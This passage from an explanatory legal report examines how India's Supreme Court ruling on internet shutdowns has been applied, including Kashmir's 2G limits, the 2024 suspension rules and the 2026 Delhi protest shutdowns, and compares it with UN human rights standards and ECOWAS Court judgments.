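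More favourable assessments emphasised the ruling's value for later cases. In *The devil's in the (future) detail*, published on the day of the judgment, Bhatia (2020) wrote that the ruling gave no effective relief because the Court had made no finding, but that it restated important constitutional principles. Mukhopadhyay and Gupta thank him as a member of the legal team, so he was not a neutral observer. An opinion piece in Business Standard expressed regret that the people of the valley had not received full relief, but predicted that the ruling would make future shutdowns more difficult. That would depend on officials publishing their orders, because a challenger without them would be in the same position as Bhasin was in 2019.

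## Have Indian governments and courts applied the ruling?

Indian governments and courts have applied the ruling only in part. In November 2024 the national government wrote several of the Court's requirements into new rules, including that officials publish every suspension order and consider other means before issuing one. By then, many states had spent years cutting the internet without publishing their orders, and the Supreme Court had declined to supervise them. In a prominent test of the new rules, the government cut mobile data in Delhi during two waves of protest in 2026. None of the reported hearings up to 25 November 2026 produced a ruling on whether those cuts were lawful.

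### Kashmir at 2G speed

After the partial reopening of January 2020, the administration of Jammu and Kashmir kept mobile data at 2G speed, which is too slow for video calls and most online lessons, and the Covid-19 pandemic soon made people depend on both. The Foundation for Media Professionals, an Indian journalists' organisation, asked the Supreme Court to lift the limit, as did an individual petitioner, Soayib Qureshi, and an association of private schools. According to a summary on Lawtext, a case-law website, they argued that slow data violated the rights to health, education and free expression, that the orders covered the whole territory without distinction, and that the authorities had never set up a Review Committee. If the last claim was true, the only body responsible for checking suspension orders did not exist four months after the Court had told it to meet regularly.

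The Supreme Court of India ruled on *Foundation for Media Professionals versus Union Territory of Jammu and Kashmir* (2020) on 11 May 2020. It created a special committee to "immediately determine the necessity of the continuation of the restrictions" (quoted by One Law Street). The members were the national home secretary, the national communications secretary and the chief secretary of Jammu and Kashmir. The Court did not decide whether the speed limit was constitutional or give the petitioners a remedy, as Sen (2020) points out in *Covid-19 and the Indian Supreme Court’s refusal to lift internet restrictions*.

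This committee was less independent than the Review Committee whose absence the petitioners had complained about. Unlike that body, it had no senior legal official, and the national home secretary headed it. His ministry supervised the territory, so he was judging a policy for which he shared responsibility. The judges said that restrictions should cover "only those areas, where there is absolute necessity", but left the committee to decide which areas those were.

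Full-speed mobile data came back on 5 February 2021, almost nine months after the second ruling and 18 months after the blackout began. The judges did not find any particular restriction unlawful in either case, or order the authorities to lift one.

### Publication

Of the duties the ruling imposed in 2020, publishing shutdown orders is the easiest to check. *Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024), an article for the Oxford Human Rights Hub, cites 428 shutdowns in India between 2020 and 2024 and reports that most of the state governments responsible did not publish their orders. Between January 2020 and December 2022, 18 of India's 28 states cut the internet at least once, and 11 of those 18 did not publish their orders, according to a parliamentary committee's report cited in the article.

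These figures count governments rather than orders, so they do not measure the share of orders that stayed secret. A state that left one order unpublished counts the same as one that left dozens unpublished. Still, 11 out of 18 is a poor result for a duty that takes almost no effort to carry out. Secrecy is also hard to justify on security grounds once a shutdown has started, because people in the area already know their phones have stopped working.

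People can request an unpublished order under India's right-to-information law, but Maheshwari and Daka note that officials can refuse on grounds of national sovereignty and integrity and have up to 30 days to reply. Most shutdowns are over by then. Going to court can be faster. In 2022, West Bengal published an order suspending the internet during school exams, along with the Review Committee's findings, only after someone challenged it. After reading both, the High Court stayed the shutdown as disproportionate.

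In 2021, the parliamentary committee on communications and information technology had proposed that the national government keep a public database of every suspension, according to *2024 Draft Telecom Rules on Interception, Temporary Suspension of Services* (Surya, 2024), an analysis for PRS Legislative Research, an Indian institute that studies legislation. In February 2023, the committee was still asking the telecommunications and home ministries to make states follow the rules and the Court's guidelines.

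### Reasons

The Software Freedom Law Center India (SFLC), a legal services organisation that tracks and litigates against shutdowns, examined the orders it could obtain and describes the results in the Internet Society's *Unlawful Expansion of Internet Shutdown Powers in India* (2025). The state of Manipur gave the same justification for two orders, dated 8 and 23 November 2023: "apprehension that some anti-social elements might use social media extensively" to spread images and hate speech. SFLC found similarly general wording in orders from Jammu and Kashmir, Haryana, Rajasthan, Punjab and Odisha.

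Manipur had suffered serious ethnic violence that year, and the fear may well have been justified. But the Court had told officials to consider the stage an emergency has reached, and Manipur's officials repeated the same sentence two weeks later with no sign that they had done so. The sentence also does not name any place where they expected violence or explain why blocking the social media platforms would have been inadequate. SFLC obtained many of its orders through information requests, and most orders have never become public, so its sample cannot show how common such wording is across India.

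A Bihar order dated 27 March 2023 suspended internet service and blocked named websites and apps. The apps included Google+, Viber and WeChat, which SFLC says no longer existed in India. Officials had probably copied an old list. SFLC also argues that the order exceeded the powers in the 2024 Rules. Those rules did not exist in March 2023, so the argument has to be based on the 2017 rules, which also cover the suspension of telecom services and do not mention individual apps.

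If SFLC is right about the limits of the power, the necessity test becomes harder to apply. In Anuradha Bhasin, the petitioners cited earlier Bihar orders that blocked only social media as proof that a milder measure was available. A home secretary who lacks the power to block one app under the suspension rules might claim that cutting all mobile data was the mildest step open to her. A court could reply that the government as a whole must consider alternatives, including using its separate statutory power to block particular websites. Otherwise, the limits on the home secretary's power would justify a broader shutdown.

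### Review, and the Court's refusal to supervise it

Nobody outside government can say how well the Review Committees work, because governments rarely publish the committees' findings. The 2023 study by the Internet Freedom Foundation and Human Rights Watch, on which Maheshwari and Daka draw, found that neither the findings nor the shutdown orders were available. The committees also have a heavy workload. Surya explains that the same senior officials review the interception of calls and messages, and the home ministry said in 2014 that the national government alone issued an average of 7,500 to 9,000 interception orders a month. A Cabinet Secretary with that many orders to review is unlikely to examine a two-day shutdown closely.

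The Foundation for Media Professionals asked the Supreme Court to enforce both duties by making governments publish their suspension orders and set up working Review Committees. A bench led by Justice Gavai refused in December 2023, the Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court refuses to monitor adherence to ruling on internet shutdowns* reports. The judges said that their authority in the case had ended with the 2020 judgment and that the foundation could not reopen it by a miscellaneous application. They added that the constitution already obliges all authorities to act in aid of the Supreme Court, so anyone with a complaint should use the ordinary legal remedies. They also doubted that one order could fit every situation. They were about to dismiss the application when the foundation's lawyer asked to withdraw it.

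The procedural point is reasonable, because a court that reopened every decided case in which officials were slow to comply would have little time for new ones. But the remaining remedies are poorly suited to making 11 state governments disclose their files. A contempt petition requires an identifiable official who wilfully disobeyed an order, and a new petition normally concerns one shutdown, which will probably end before the hearing.

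The following month, Gavai took a different line. The foundation had another application pending from 2020, in the already decided 4G case, seeking the orders of the special committee that the Court had created. Counsel for Jammu and Kashmir objected that the administration had already complied with earlier requests and that the Court had dismissed a contempt petition, The Wire reports. At a hearing on 30 January 2024, Gavai and Justice Karol responded that "review orders are not meant to be kept in the cupboard" (Kashmir Images, 2024). They took the provisional view that the administration had to publish the committee's orders but not its deliberations. The administration agreed to do so on 23 February, according to *Will Publish Review Committee's Orders On Internet Shutdown* (Bawa, 2024).

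Both applications came from the same organisation and arose in cases the Court had already closed, so procedure alone does not easily explain why they were treated differently. The judges may have felt more responsible for a committee they had set up themselves. Surya reads the Court's remarks as requiring every Review Committee to publish its findings. The principle behind the remarks favours that reading, but the Court had recorded only a provisional view and a promise from one administration, about restrictions that had ended three years earlier. Another state could still argue that nobody had ordered it to publish anything.

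### The 2024 Rules

The Government of India's *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension Of Services) Rules, 2024* came into force on 22 November 2024 and replaced the 2017 rules. They were made under the Telecommunications Act of 2023, which keeps the old grounds for a suspension. The signing procedure is also unchanged. The table compares the other main provisions with the older rules and the judgment.

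| Matter | 2017 Rules | 2020 judgment | 2024 Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | No duty | Authorities must publish all orders | Authorities must publish all orders, with no deadline or place specified |
| Alternatives | No mention | Only the least restrictive measure | The authority must have considered that no "other reasonable means" can achieve the aim |
| Area and service | No mention | Area must match the emergency | The order must define both clearly |
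| Length | No maximum until November 2020, then 15 days for each order | No indefinite suspension | 15 days for each order |
| First review | Within five working days | No change | Within five days |
| Later reviews | None | Every seven working days | None |
| Committee's powers | To record findings | To review proportionality as well | To record findings and set the order aside |
| Committee's members | Three senior officials | No change | Three senior officials in the same posts |

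The clause on alternatives is the most important addition because it puts a version of the necessity test in the rules. It is stricter than the Act, under which an order need only be "expedient". An official who never considered alternatives such as extra patrols or a public denial of a rumour has broken the rule, and a court can quash the order without deciding how dangerous the situation was. However, the clause does not require the official to list the rejected alternatives in the order. It also does not specify how effective an alternative must be to count as "reasonable", which Ramana also left open.

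The power to set an order aside fixes an obvious defect in the 2017 rules, but its value is limited because the committee may take five days to meet. For a 72-hour order signed on a Monday, the committee's deadline is now Saturday instead of the following Monday, but service returns on Thursday. Most short shutdown orders can therefore expire before the committee reviews them. A finding that an order was unlawful could still restrain later orders if the public could read it, but the rules do not require the committee to publish its findings.

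The government had already added the 15-day limit to the 2017 rules in November 2020, and the 2024 Rules keep it. But nothing in the rules prevents an official from signing a new order when the old one expires. Access Now counted 16 consecutive orders in Jammu and Kashmir in 2022. Each was for a three-day shutdown, which was within the limit, but together they would come to 48 days. Under the 2024 Rules, each order would go to the committee separately, and the committee would not have to consider the total length.

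The Court had ordered a review every seven working days until the legislature filled the gap, but the 2024 Rules require no further review after the first. The government may argue that the 15-day limit filled the gap. A challenger could reasonably answer that a ministry's rules cannot displace a requirement that the judges derived from the constitution. The missing reviews matter little for a single order, because if the committee first meets on the fifth day, the next review would be due at about the time the order expires. They matter more when officials renew orders repeatedly, because the Court required each review to consider whether the suspension was still proportionate, while the new rules require the committee only to check the order against the Act.

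The final text also omits several proposals the parliamentary committee made in 2021. The committee had recommended defining "public emergency" and "public safety", adding retired judges and other outsiders to the Review Committees, and issuing uniform guidelines to the states. Bihar already had guidelines that treated a shutdown as a last resort and exempted some government services, such as banking and railways. The 2024 Rules contain no such exemption, so they do not reflect even the Court's weak direction to consider leaving hospitals and banks online.

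The most serious omission is that failing to publish an order has no consequence. An order lapses if the home secretary does not confirm it in time, but an unpublished order stays in force, and the people it disconnects must find a copy before they can challenge it. The government could have closed this gap by adding one sentence saying that an order takes effect only when it appears on a named official website.

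### Delhi in July 2026

In the summer of 2026, the Cockroach Janta Party, a protest movement, occupied the area around Jantar Mantar, a customary protest site in central Delhi, to demand the education minister's resignation over a leaked medical entrance exam. On 20 July, the first day of a parliamentary session, its supporters marched towards parliament. The protesters said mobile internet stopped at about 10 a.m. According to Ajker Patrika, a Bangladeshi newspaper summarising Indian press reports, two unnamed officials at large telecom companies confirmed the government had ordered the cut and said service returned at about 6 p.m.

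The government had not published the order when those reports appeared, and it was unclear which authority had issued it. The Internet Freedom Foundation said this breached both Anuradha Bhasin and the 2024 Rules. It also pointed out that unless an order is published, nobody can tell whether the right official signed it or whether the Review Committee will examine it in time.

The order soon became public. By 24 July, SFLC had petitioned the Delhi High Court to quash six home ministry orders, issued between 17 and 23 July, that suspended mobile internet within about 1.5 kilometres of Jantar Mantar. According to Jha's *PIL before Delhi High Court challenges internet shutdown around Jantar Mantar*, SFLC argued that the orders merely repeated the statutory phrases "public safety" and "public emergency", and that the ministry had not considered ordinary policing or crowd control. It also complained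 that shutdowns had repeatedly been reported before the orders were publicly available. This claim was more cautious than the foundation's, and SFLC accepted that it would need evidence about each order. It blamed these delays partly on the lack of any legal duty to publish an order when it takes effect.

SFLC also objected that an under-secretary had issued the orders, an official well below the minimum rank of joint secretary. The government might have answered that the under-secretary had only signed on the home secretary's behalf. Judges could have decided this question from the documents, without taking a view on the protest. The Supreme Court had left a very similar objection unanswered in 2020.

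The High Court did not reach it either. On 24 July the petition was still off the court's list because of formatting errors. The education minister resigned the next day, the movement ended its protest, and the government restored mobile internet soon afterwards. SFLC withdrew the petition on Monday 27 July (*Plea against Internet shutdown around Jantar Mantar withdrawn from Delhi HC*, The Pioneer, 2026), only a few days after the case began. SFLC might have been able to continue part of the case, because it had also asked the judges to require publication of all future orders, and that request did not depend on whether the internet was back.

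### Delhi in October 2026

The movement called a second protest for Saturday 10 October to demand the resignation of Gyanesh Kumar, the Chief Election Commissioner, over a disputed revision of the electoral rolls. The authorities announced that they would close 57 Metro stations and restrict trains into the city. On 9 October the Supreme Court told them to reconsider and said that there must be no "complete prohibition" on Metro and rail services, but its order did not concern the internet.

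At 10 pm that day, mobile data stopped within four kilometres of Raisina Hill, where India's main government buildings stand, and it stayed off until 10 pm on 10 October. Wi-Fi, fixed broadband and other telecom services continued. *Home Secy Apologises To SC After Contempt Notice* (Saxena, 2026) reports these details from an affidavit by the national home secretary, Govind Mohan. The affidavit may not cover every shutdown, because SFLC also recorded some in October in Bawana, Nangloi and other places on the city's outskirts, far outside the four-kilometre radius. If SFLC's records are right, those shutdowns must have been made under other orders.

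Two judges, Bagchi and Mohana, held a special hearing on Sunday 11 October. They found a prima facie case of contempt, meaning enough of a case to require an answer, and issued notices to Mohan, the Delhi police commissioner and the chair of the Metro company. The alleged contempt was a breach of the 9 October directions on Metro and rail services (Roy, *Prima facie contempt case made out over Delhi Metro restrictions during protests*). The notices were therefore not a finding that the mobile cut was unlawful, and the judges had not yet found anyone guilty of contempt over the Metro.

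The judges also gave interim directions for the coming days, including one on the internet. Business Today quotes this direction as "internet facilities should function unhindered", while India Today NE's *Supreme Court directs Delhi to prevent illegal detentions* describes it as subject to law and order requirements. If the direction had no such exception, it went further than Anuradha Bhasin by preventing any shutdown in the capital for the time being; otherwise, it added little to existing law. Mohan seems to have feared the stricter reading, because he asked the Court to modify the direction so that the government could suspend the internet "in situations of necessity". Either way, the direction came too late for the people affected by the October cut, whose service had returned the night before.

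In his affidavit, Mohan defended the shutdown as "a proportionate measure", given the scale of the events and the risk of disorder. He said that the Delhi police had requested it and that officials had considered the request in accordance with law. Some of the facts support him. The shutdown lasted one day, covered a defined area and left fixed connections working, so it was far narrower than the Kashmir blackout.

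But the passages that Saxena quotes do not mention any alternatives that officials considered, and the case would probably depend on this part of the test. On 10 October the authorities also restricted entry and exit at 45 Metro stations, prohibited gatherings in parts of the city and, according to press reports, detained more than 7,000 people. Mohan would have to explain what the mobile cut added to these measures. If the police had already stopped the crowd from assembling, the extra benefit may have been small, while the cut affected everyone within four kilometres who relied on mobile data. The government could reply that officials had to decide the evening before, without knowing whether the other measures would work. That argument is reasonable for the first few hours but weaker for the following evening.

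A separate petition asked the Supreme Court to examine the mobile cut itself (Thapliyal, 2026, *PIL In Supreme Court Seeks Scrutiny Of Central Delhi Internet Shutdown*). The later hearings mostly dealt with other matters. On 15 October, Solicitor General Tushar Mehta objected to headlines saying the government had apologised. He said every reply to a contempt notice opens with an unconditional apology and then gives the official's defence. Justice Bagchi thought this made the apology look qualified (Rediff, 2026, *SC clarifies stance on govt apologies in contempt proceedings*). The judges ordered the police to preserve camera footage and other digital evidence. They already had 46 related matters before them and asked lawyers not to file more (Business Standard, *Supreme Court hears contempt plea on order against Metro restrictions*).

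On 3 November the argument turned to where people may protest and for how long. The Court had told the police to produce their orders prohibiting gatherings. Menaka Guruswamy, for the petitioners, complained that the police had filed a justification for an order without the order itself, while Mehta said that one of his affidavits contained the information. DNA's *Supreme Court's Landmark Order On Protests* describes the exchange, which closely resembles the dispute over missing orders in the Kashmir case. The 2020 judgment requires the state to produce such orders on its own initiative, so the exchange should have been unnecessary.

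On 25 November the judges gave the national and Delhi governments another 10 days to answer the petitions about detentions, and the petitioners a further week to reply. ETV Bharat's *Plea Against Detentions During Anti-CEC Protests* (2026) reports that the police denied detaining anyone on 10 October. In October, the police commissioner had told the same Court that detainees were given hot meals and released within two to six hours. The police may be relying on a legal distinction between detaining people and merely holding them, but the change is still a reason for judges to check official accounts of the day, including why the mobile cut was needed, before deferring to them. The reports of these hearings mention no decision on that cut or on Mohan's request to modify the direction of 11 October.

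### Has the ruling reduced shutdowns?

India now records far fewer shutdowns than it once did. NDTV's *8 Times In 10 Months* (2026) gives SFLC's counts for several years.

| Year | Shutdowns in India |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 136 |
| 2021 | 100 |
| 2025 | 65 |
| 2026, to 10 October | 32 |

At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 41 shutdowns, less than a third of the 2018 figure. Delhi had the most of the 32, with eight, followed by Manipur with seven.

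The timing is only weak evidence that the Supreme Court's January 2020 ruling reduced shutdowns. SFLC still counted 100 in 2021, and without the figures for 2019 and 2020, it is impossible to tell whether the number dropped when the court ruled. A prompt effect would also be surprising, because most of the states that shut down the internet were not publishing their orders.

Most of the fall in shutdowns since 2022 appears to have been in Jammu and Kashmir. Access Now counted at least 84 shutdowns in India in 2022, at least 49 of them in Jammu and Kashmir. SFLC's count for 2026 includes only four there. On these figures, the territory accounts for 45 of the 52 shutdowns by which the national total fell, though the comparison is rough because the two organisations use different methods and 2026 was not over. The ruling applied more directly to Jammu and Kashmir than to anywhere else, yet the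 authorities there were still ordering shutdowns almost weekly two years later. A change after 2022, such as in the security situation or official policy, probably explains more of the fall than the ruling does.

The ruling may still have contributed. Legal advisers can use it to persuade a cautious home secretary not to sign a weakly justified order, and the data don't include unsigned orders. A better test would compare states that publish their orders with those that don't. If the ruling reduces shutdowns through publicity, they should have fallen faster in the states that publish.

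Shutdown counts also miss some of what the judges were trying to change. The Court required each shutdown to be limited in time but did not cap the number of shutdowns, so an authority that obeys may issue several short orders instead of one open-ended order. The 16 consecutive orders of 2022 added 16 to Access Now's total, although a single shutdown of the same length would have added one. Partial compliance can therefore raise the count, and a return to long blackouts could lower it. To measure the ruling's effect properly, researchers would need the hours of lost service and the number of people affected, which would be easier to calculate if governments published every order.

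## What do United Nations bodies require before a shutdown?

Under the main UN treaty on civil rights, a government that shuts down a network must show that it acted under a clear, published law, for one of a short list of aims, and by the least intrusive means available. The treaty binds the states that have joined it, including India. The Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 member states, has condemned unlawful shutdowns since 2016, but its resolutions are not binding. In 2022 the office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights went further, concluding that governments should never impose a blanket shutdown and that a court or another independent body should approve any narrower shutdown in advance.

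### Article 19(3) and the general comments

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. Its third paragraph lets a state restrict that freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. The Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the treaty, treats proportionality as part of necessity, although the paragraph does not mention it.

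Exam shutdowns are hard to justify because preventing cheating is not on the closed list of aims. A government would have to present it as protecting public order or the rights of honest candidates, and then explain why a less restrictive measure, such as collecting phones at the door, was not enough. *Internet shutdowns* (Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, 2022) cites 38 exam shutdowns between 2016 and 2021, almost all of them nationwide.

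The Committee sets out its reading of the treaty in general comments, which carry weight with courts but do not bind states as the treaty does. According to the High Commissioner's study, General Comment 34 (2011), on free expression, treats generic bans on the operation of certain sites and systems as incompatible with Article 19(3). In General Comment 37 (2020), on peaceful assembly, the Committee tells states not to block or hinder internet connectivity in relation to such assemblies. It adds that a government may not invoke national security when its own suppression of rights has caused security to deteriorate.

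Central Delhi lost mobile data during protests in July and October 2026. The October cut is hard to reconcile with General Comment 37. The home secretary ordered it the evening before anyone had gathered. He could answer that he feared disorder and that the comment protects only peaceful gatherings, but he was relying on a prediction.

According to the study, a law that refers to national security or public order without specifying the circumstances and conditions for a shutdown is likely to be too imprecise to meet the legality requirement. By that standard, India's rules could fail on legality before a court considers necessity, because they still do not define a "public emergency".

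The state also bears the burden of proof, which many governments have not begun to meet. The KeepItOn coalition recorded 931 shutdowns between 2016 and 2021, and in 228 of them the official justification was unknown. In 138 cases, nobody had identified the authority that gave the order.

### The Council's wording from 2016 to 2026

In resolution 32/13, *The promotion, protection and enjoyment of human rights on the Internet* (2016), the UN Human Rights Council condemned "measures to intentionally prevent or disrupt access to or dissemination of information online" and called on states to stop them. The condemnation covers only measures "in violation of international human rights law". A government that considers its own shutdowns lawful can therefore support the resolution and keep ordering them, which may be why the Council adopted it without a vote.

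Russia and China led four amendments to other parts of the text and withdrew one. The other three failed by 15 votes to 23, 17 to 25 and 18 to 24, and India voted for all of them, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Human Rights Council on its thirty-second session* (2016). *UNHRC: Reject attempts to weaken resolution on Human Rights and the Internet*, an appeal by the free speech organisation ARTICLE 19 and more than 80 others, describes these amendments. One would have removed the statement that free expression applies "regardless of frontiers" and through any medium. Another would have deleted references to a human rights-based approach to internet access, and the third would have added language on hate speech.

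None of these amendments, as ARTICLE 19 describes them, concerned the shutdown clause. After losing the votes, China dissociated itself from two paragraphs, but in the adopted text both concern the human rights-based approach. India's votes are therefore evidence that it wanted a weaker resolution on online rights, but only indirect evidence of its position on shutdowns.

Access Now reports that in 2018 Egypt, with support from China, South Africa, Poland and Pakistan, questioned whether to keep the shutdown clause. Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and others defended it and obtained a stronger version. The new clause dropped the word "intentionally" and referred to an individual's ability to seek, receive or impart information. This makes it harder for an official to argue that cutting off bystanders was only a side effect. The clause also called on states to bring their domestic laws and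 practices into line with their obligations.

The draft of the UN Human Rights Council's 2021 resolution of the same title (47/16) named "Internet shutdowns and online censorship" as examples of what it condemned. The draft also added the freedoms of association and peaceful assembly to the clause on domestic law and requested the study that the High Commissioner's office published in 2022.

The UN Human Rights Council's draft 2024 resolution on the subject added the blocking of communication platforms to its preamble. It also condemned measures that disrupt "meaningful connectivity", which it defined as a level of connection that gives users a safe, accessible and productive experience at an affordable cost. The 2G service in Jammu and Kashmir would have fallen well short of that standard, although people there were nominally online.

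The 2024 draft probably does not condemn lawful shutdowns, although its wording is less clear than in 2021. In the 2021 text, the words "in violation of international human rights law" clearly applied to shutdowns. The 2024 draft condemns unlawful measures "as well as other measures" that disrupt meaningful connectivity, including shutdowns, so read literally it condemns every shutdown. But the preamble still condemns shutdowns used "intentionally and arbitrarily", and states that wanted an absolute ban would probably have written one openly.

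Two later resolutions also covered interference short of a shutdown. The UN Human Rights Council's *Resolution on human rights defenders and new and emerging technologies* (2025) added throttling and filtering to the measures addressed. On 6 July 2026 the Council unanimously adopted a resolution on freedom of expression. According to Media Rights Agenda's *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution* (2026), it condemned shutdowns, platform blocking and throttling, and required measures taken for national security or public order to be lawful, legitimate, necessary and proportionate. The UN Human Rights Council's programme (2026) for that day lists no amendments to the resolution.

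Open resistance to the wording had therefore faded by 2026, but Access Now's annual count of shutdowns kept rising through 2025. A government can easily agree to condemn unlawful shutdowns when it can decide for itself which shutdowns are unlawful.

### What a resolution can do

The Council uses "condemns" to express disapproval and "calls upon" to make a request. Neither term creates a legal duty, and the resolution sets no penalty for a state that ignores the request. A state that breaches Article 19(3) does break the law, but under the Covenant rather than the resolution. Engadget's *UN rights council condemns the disruption of internet access* noted in 2016 that people can still cite a non-binding resolution in later cases. A lawyer might use it to show a judge how states understand free expression online, and the argument is stronger against a government that joined the consensus.

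The Council can also direct UN investigators. In 2026 it held a special session on Iran's repression of nationwide protests. UN Watch's *The situation of human rights in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), a summary by an advocacy group, describes the resulting resolution as highly critical of the national internet shutdown. The resolution extended the mandates of a fact-finding mission and a special rapporteur, an independent expert who reports to the Council. These investigators can document what happened during a blackout but cannot order an operator to restore service.

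### The telecommunications treaty

Some states defend shutdowns under a different treaty, the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that sets standards for connecting networks. In Article 34, member states reserve the right to cut off private telecommunications that appear dangerous to their security or contrary to their laws, public order or decency, provided they follow their national law. In Article 35, they reserve the right to suspend international service, entirely or for certain kinds of traffic, provided they immediately notify the other members through the ITU's Secretary-General.

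Neither ITU article requires a government to consider whether a milder measure would be enough. The High Commissioner's office holds that states must apply the articles together with, and subject to, their human rights obligations. It rejects any argument that a government need not satisfy the narrower test in the Covenant because it has agreed with other states on a broad power to disconnect people.

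That is the better reading, because the two treaties do not conflict. The ITU articles permit a state to cut service but do not require it to, so a state complies with both treaties if it cuts service only when the Covenant allows it.

The ITU articles are also a poor substitute for a domestic shutdown law. They do not specify which official may order a shutdown, what circumstances justify one or how long it may last, so people cannot use the articles to predict when they might lose service. Article 35 covers only international service, and it requires notice, which a government can hardly give while denying the shutdown.

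The special rapporteur on peaceful assembly, whose 2021 addendum for the UN Human Rights Council sought a way to end shutdowns, recommended that the ITU issue guidance stating that these articles never authorise a shutdown. The High Commissioner's office suggests that states consider revising the articles to align them explicitly with human rights law. Revision would be slower but more secure, because such guidance would be hard to reconcile with a text that expressly mentions cutting off and suspending service.

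### The High Commissioner's six conditions

The High Commissioner's study includes throttling, 2G limits and blocks on major platforms in its definition of shutdowns, as long as they affect a large number of people. It urges states to refrain from all shutdowns, but sets six conditions for any state that imposes one anyway. India's 2024 Rules and existing court remedies together meet some of these conditions.

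| Condition in the study | Position in India |
|---|---|
| Clear, publicly available law | Published rules, but no definition of "public emergency" |
| Necessary for a legitimate aim | The statute lists the permitted purposes |
| Proportionate, least intrusive, and as narrow as possible in time, area and services | The official must consider other reasonable means and define the area and service; 15-day limit for each order |
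| Prior approval by a court or another independent body | None; the home secretary signs, and senior officials review the order afterwards |
| Advance notice to the public and operators, with the legal basis, scope and duration | Duty to publish, but no deadline |
| Timely access to an independent court, even after service returns | Challenge in a High Court, with no special timetable |

The first three conditions largely restate Article 19(3). The sixth follows from the Covenant's separate guarantee of an effective remedy. But Article 19 does not mention prior approval or advance notice, so a government could accept the Covenant and still dispute those two conditions. They are best understood as safeguards the office recommends because it has seen how often governments break the other rules.

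India falls furthest short on prior approval. The study notes criticism that India's review mechanism is not independent of the executive. An independent judge who reviewed orders in advance could refuse one before anyone lost service.

The study's sixth condition is that courts be able to declare a shutdown unlawful after it ends, because some judges treat such cases as pointless by then. The litigation over Delhi's earlier shutdowns, in July 2026, illustrates the problem. SFLC withdrew its challenge soon after mobile data came back, and no judge ruled on the orders. A ruling that a shutdown was unlawful could stop officials from issuing the same order at the next protest.

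### Can a blanket shutdown ever be proportionate?

The High Commissioner's office writes that blanket shutdowns "can never be justified", but that shutting down one communications service might be proportionate as a last resort in the most exceptional circumstances. Some UN experts have rejected shutdowns more generally. The study cites the special rapporteur on peaceful assembly, who stated that no circumstances can justify them, and three holders of the freedom of expression mandate, who concluded that Article 19(3) cannot justify them. Writing as an adviser to the Internet Society, Kreitem also calls shutdowns "never a proportionate measure" in *Governments, don’t shut down the internet*.

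The opposing approach is to judge each order on its facts, as the Indian Supreme Court did in Anuradha Bhasin. The Court accepted that a government may prohibit speech completely if lesser measures would be inadequate. Article 19(3) supports this approach because it limits the reasons for a restriction and requires necessity but does not list forbidden measures. The Covenant's drafters wrote an absolute rule where they wanted one, as in the ban on torture.

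Collateral harm is a good argument for a ban. A blanket shutdown stops people from calling an ambulance, warning their neighbours or hearing official advice, and nearly all of them had no part in whatever prompted it. Any exception to a ban would also be easy to abuse, because officials control the evidence and can end a short shutdown before a judge examines it. The office concludes from its review that shutdowns almost invariably exceed the legal limits. This is reason to be deeply suspicious of the next shutdown order, but it does not show that every shutdown is unlawful.

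The study does not say exactly what makes a shutdown "blanket", but it contrasts blanket cuts with the blocking of particular services, which suggests that the word refers to how much of the network goes down. On that reading, a total cut on a single street is a blanket shutdown, but Delhi's October cut was not, because it left fixed broadband running. Yet the study warns that where few people can afford broadband, cutting mobile data alone can amount to a complete blackout for most people.

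Suppose police find a bomb in a railway station and have good evidence that a phone call will set it off. They order every operator to cut calls and data within 500 metres for 40 minutes while they evacuate 6,000 people. Because the cut is total and affects many people, it appears to be a blanket shutdown that the office would prohibit.

A judge deciding the case on its facts would ask whether the operators could have disabled only the number connected to the bomb, and whether loudspeakers and police officers could guide people out. If the police did not know the number and had enough officers, the judge would probably uphold the shutdown. Losing phone service for forty minutes would be serious for someone having a heart attack on the platform, but leaving it on might lead to hundreds of deaths.

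A defender of the absolute ban could reply that the bomber may have added a timer, but a judge can examine the evidence for that. They could also reply that officials who learn to cut service over 500 metres for 40 minutes will soon cut it over four kilometres for a day, which is a reason to keep the exception very small. Neither reply shows that this cut would breach Article 19(3), so it is hard to argue that the Covenant prohibits shutdowns in every case.

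Even during an attack, a short shutdown can be unlawful. Suppose instead that gunmen hold the station, and police think the gunmen might be following live video of the operation. Hostages are texting the police from locked offices. A total shutdown would cut off the hostages and might not hinder the gunmen, while asking broadcasters and platforms to stop the live video would address the danger directly. A judge who decides case by case should therefore reject the shutdown, as would the experts who favour a ban. Both would also reject a region-wide blackout lasting months, because no judge who applied the necessity test seriously could approve one.

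The bomb case also exposes a weakness in the six conditions. Advance notice to the public would warn the bomber, and police might have only minutes to find a judge. The study makes no allowance for urgency in either condition. A judge on call could perhaps approve the shutdown by telephone, and the police could publish the order as soon as service returned. That would depart from the study's wording on notice but would still give people a reason for the shutdown and an order to challenge.

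## On what grounds have courts in Africa and Asia ruled on shutdowns?

Courts in Africa and Asia have usually ruled against a shutdown because the government could not cite a law that allowed it, or because the wrong official had given the order. They have seldom decided whether a milder measure would have been enough. The ECOWAS Court, which serves the Economic Community of West African States, ruled against Togo, Nigeria, Guinea and Senegal between 2020 and 2025. The Senegalese case was the only one in which both sides argued necessity and the court then ruled on it. In all four cases, the shutdown had ended months or years before the judgment.

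Anyone who claims to be the victim of a human rights violation in a member state can apply to the ECOWAS Court, provided the application is not anonymous and no other international court is dealing with the same matter. In the shutdown cases, the judges mainly applied Article 9 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which protects the right to receive information and express opinions, and Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

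| State | Shutdown | Judgment | Why the state lost | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Togo | September 2017 | June 2020 | No law | 2,000,000 CFA francs to each of eight applicants |
| Nigeria | June 2021 to January 2022 | July 2022 | No law or court order | None |
| Guinea | March and October to December 2020 | October 2023 | No law, no stated aim, disproportionate; the state filed no defence | None |
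| Senegal | June and July 2023 | May 2025 | Law too vague, aim not substantiated, milder measures not considered | 250,000 CFA francs to each of two applicants, and the same again to one of them |

### No law to rely on

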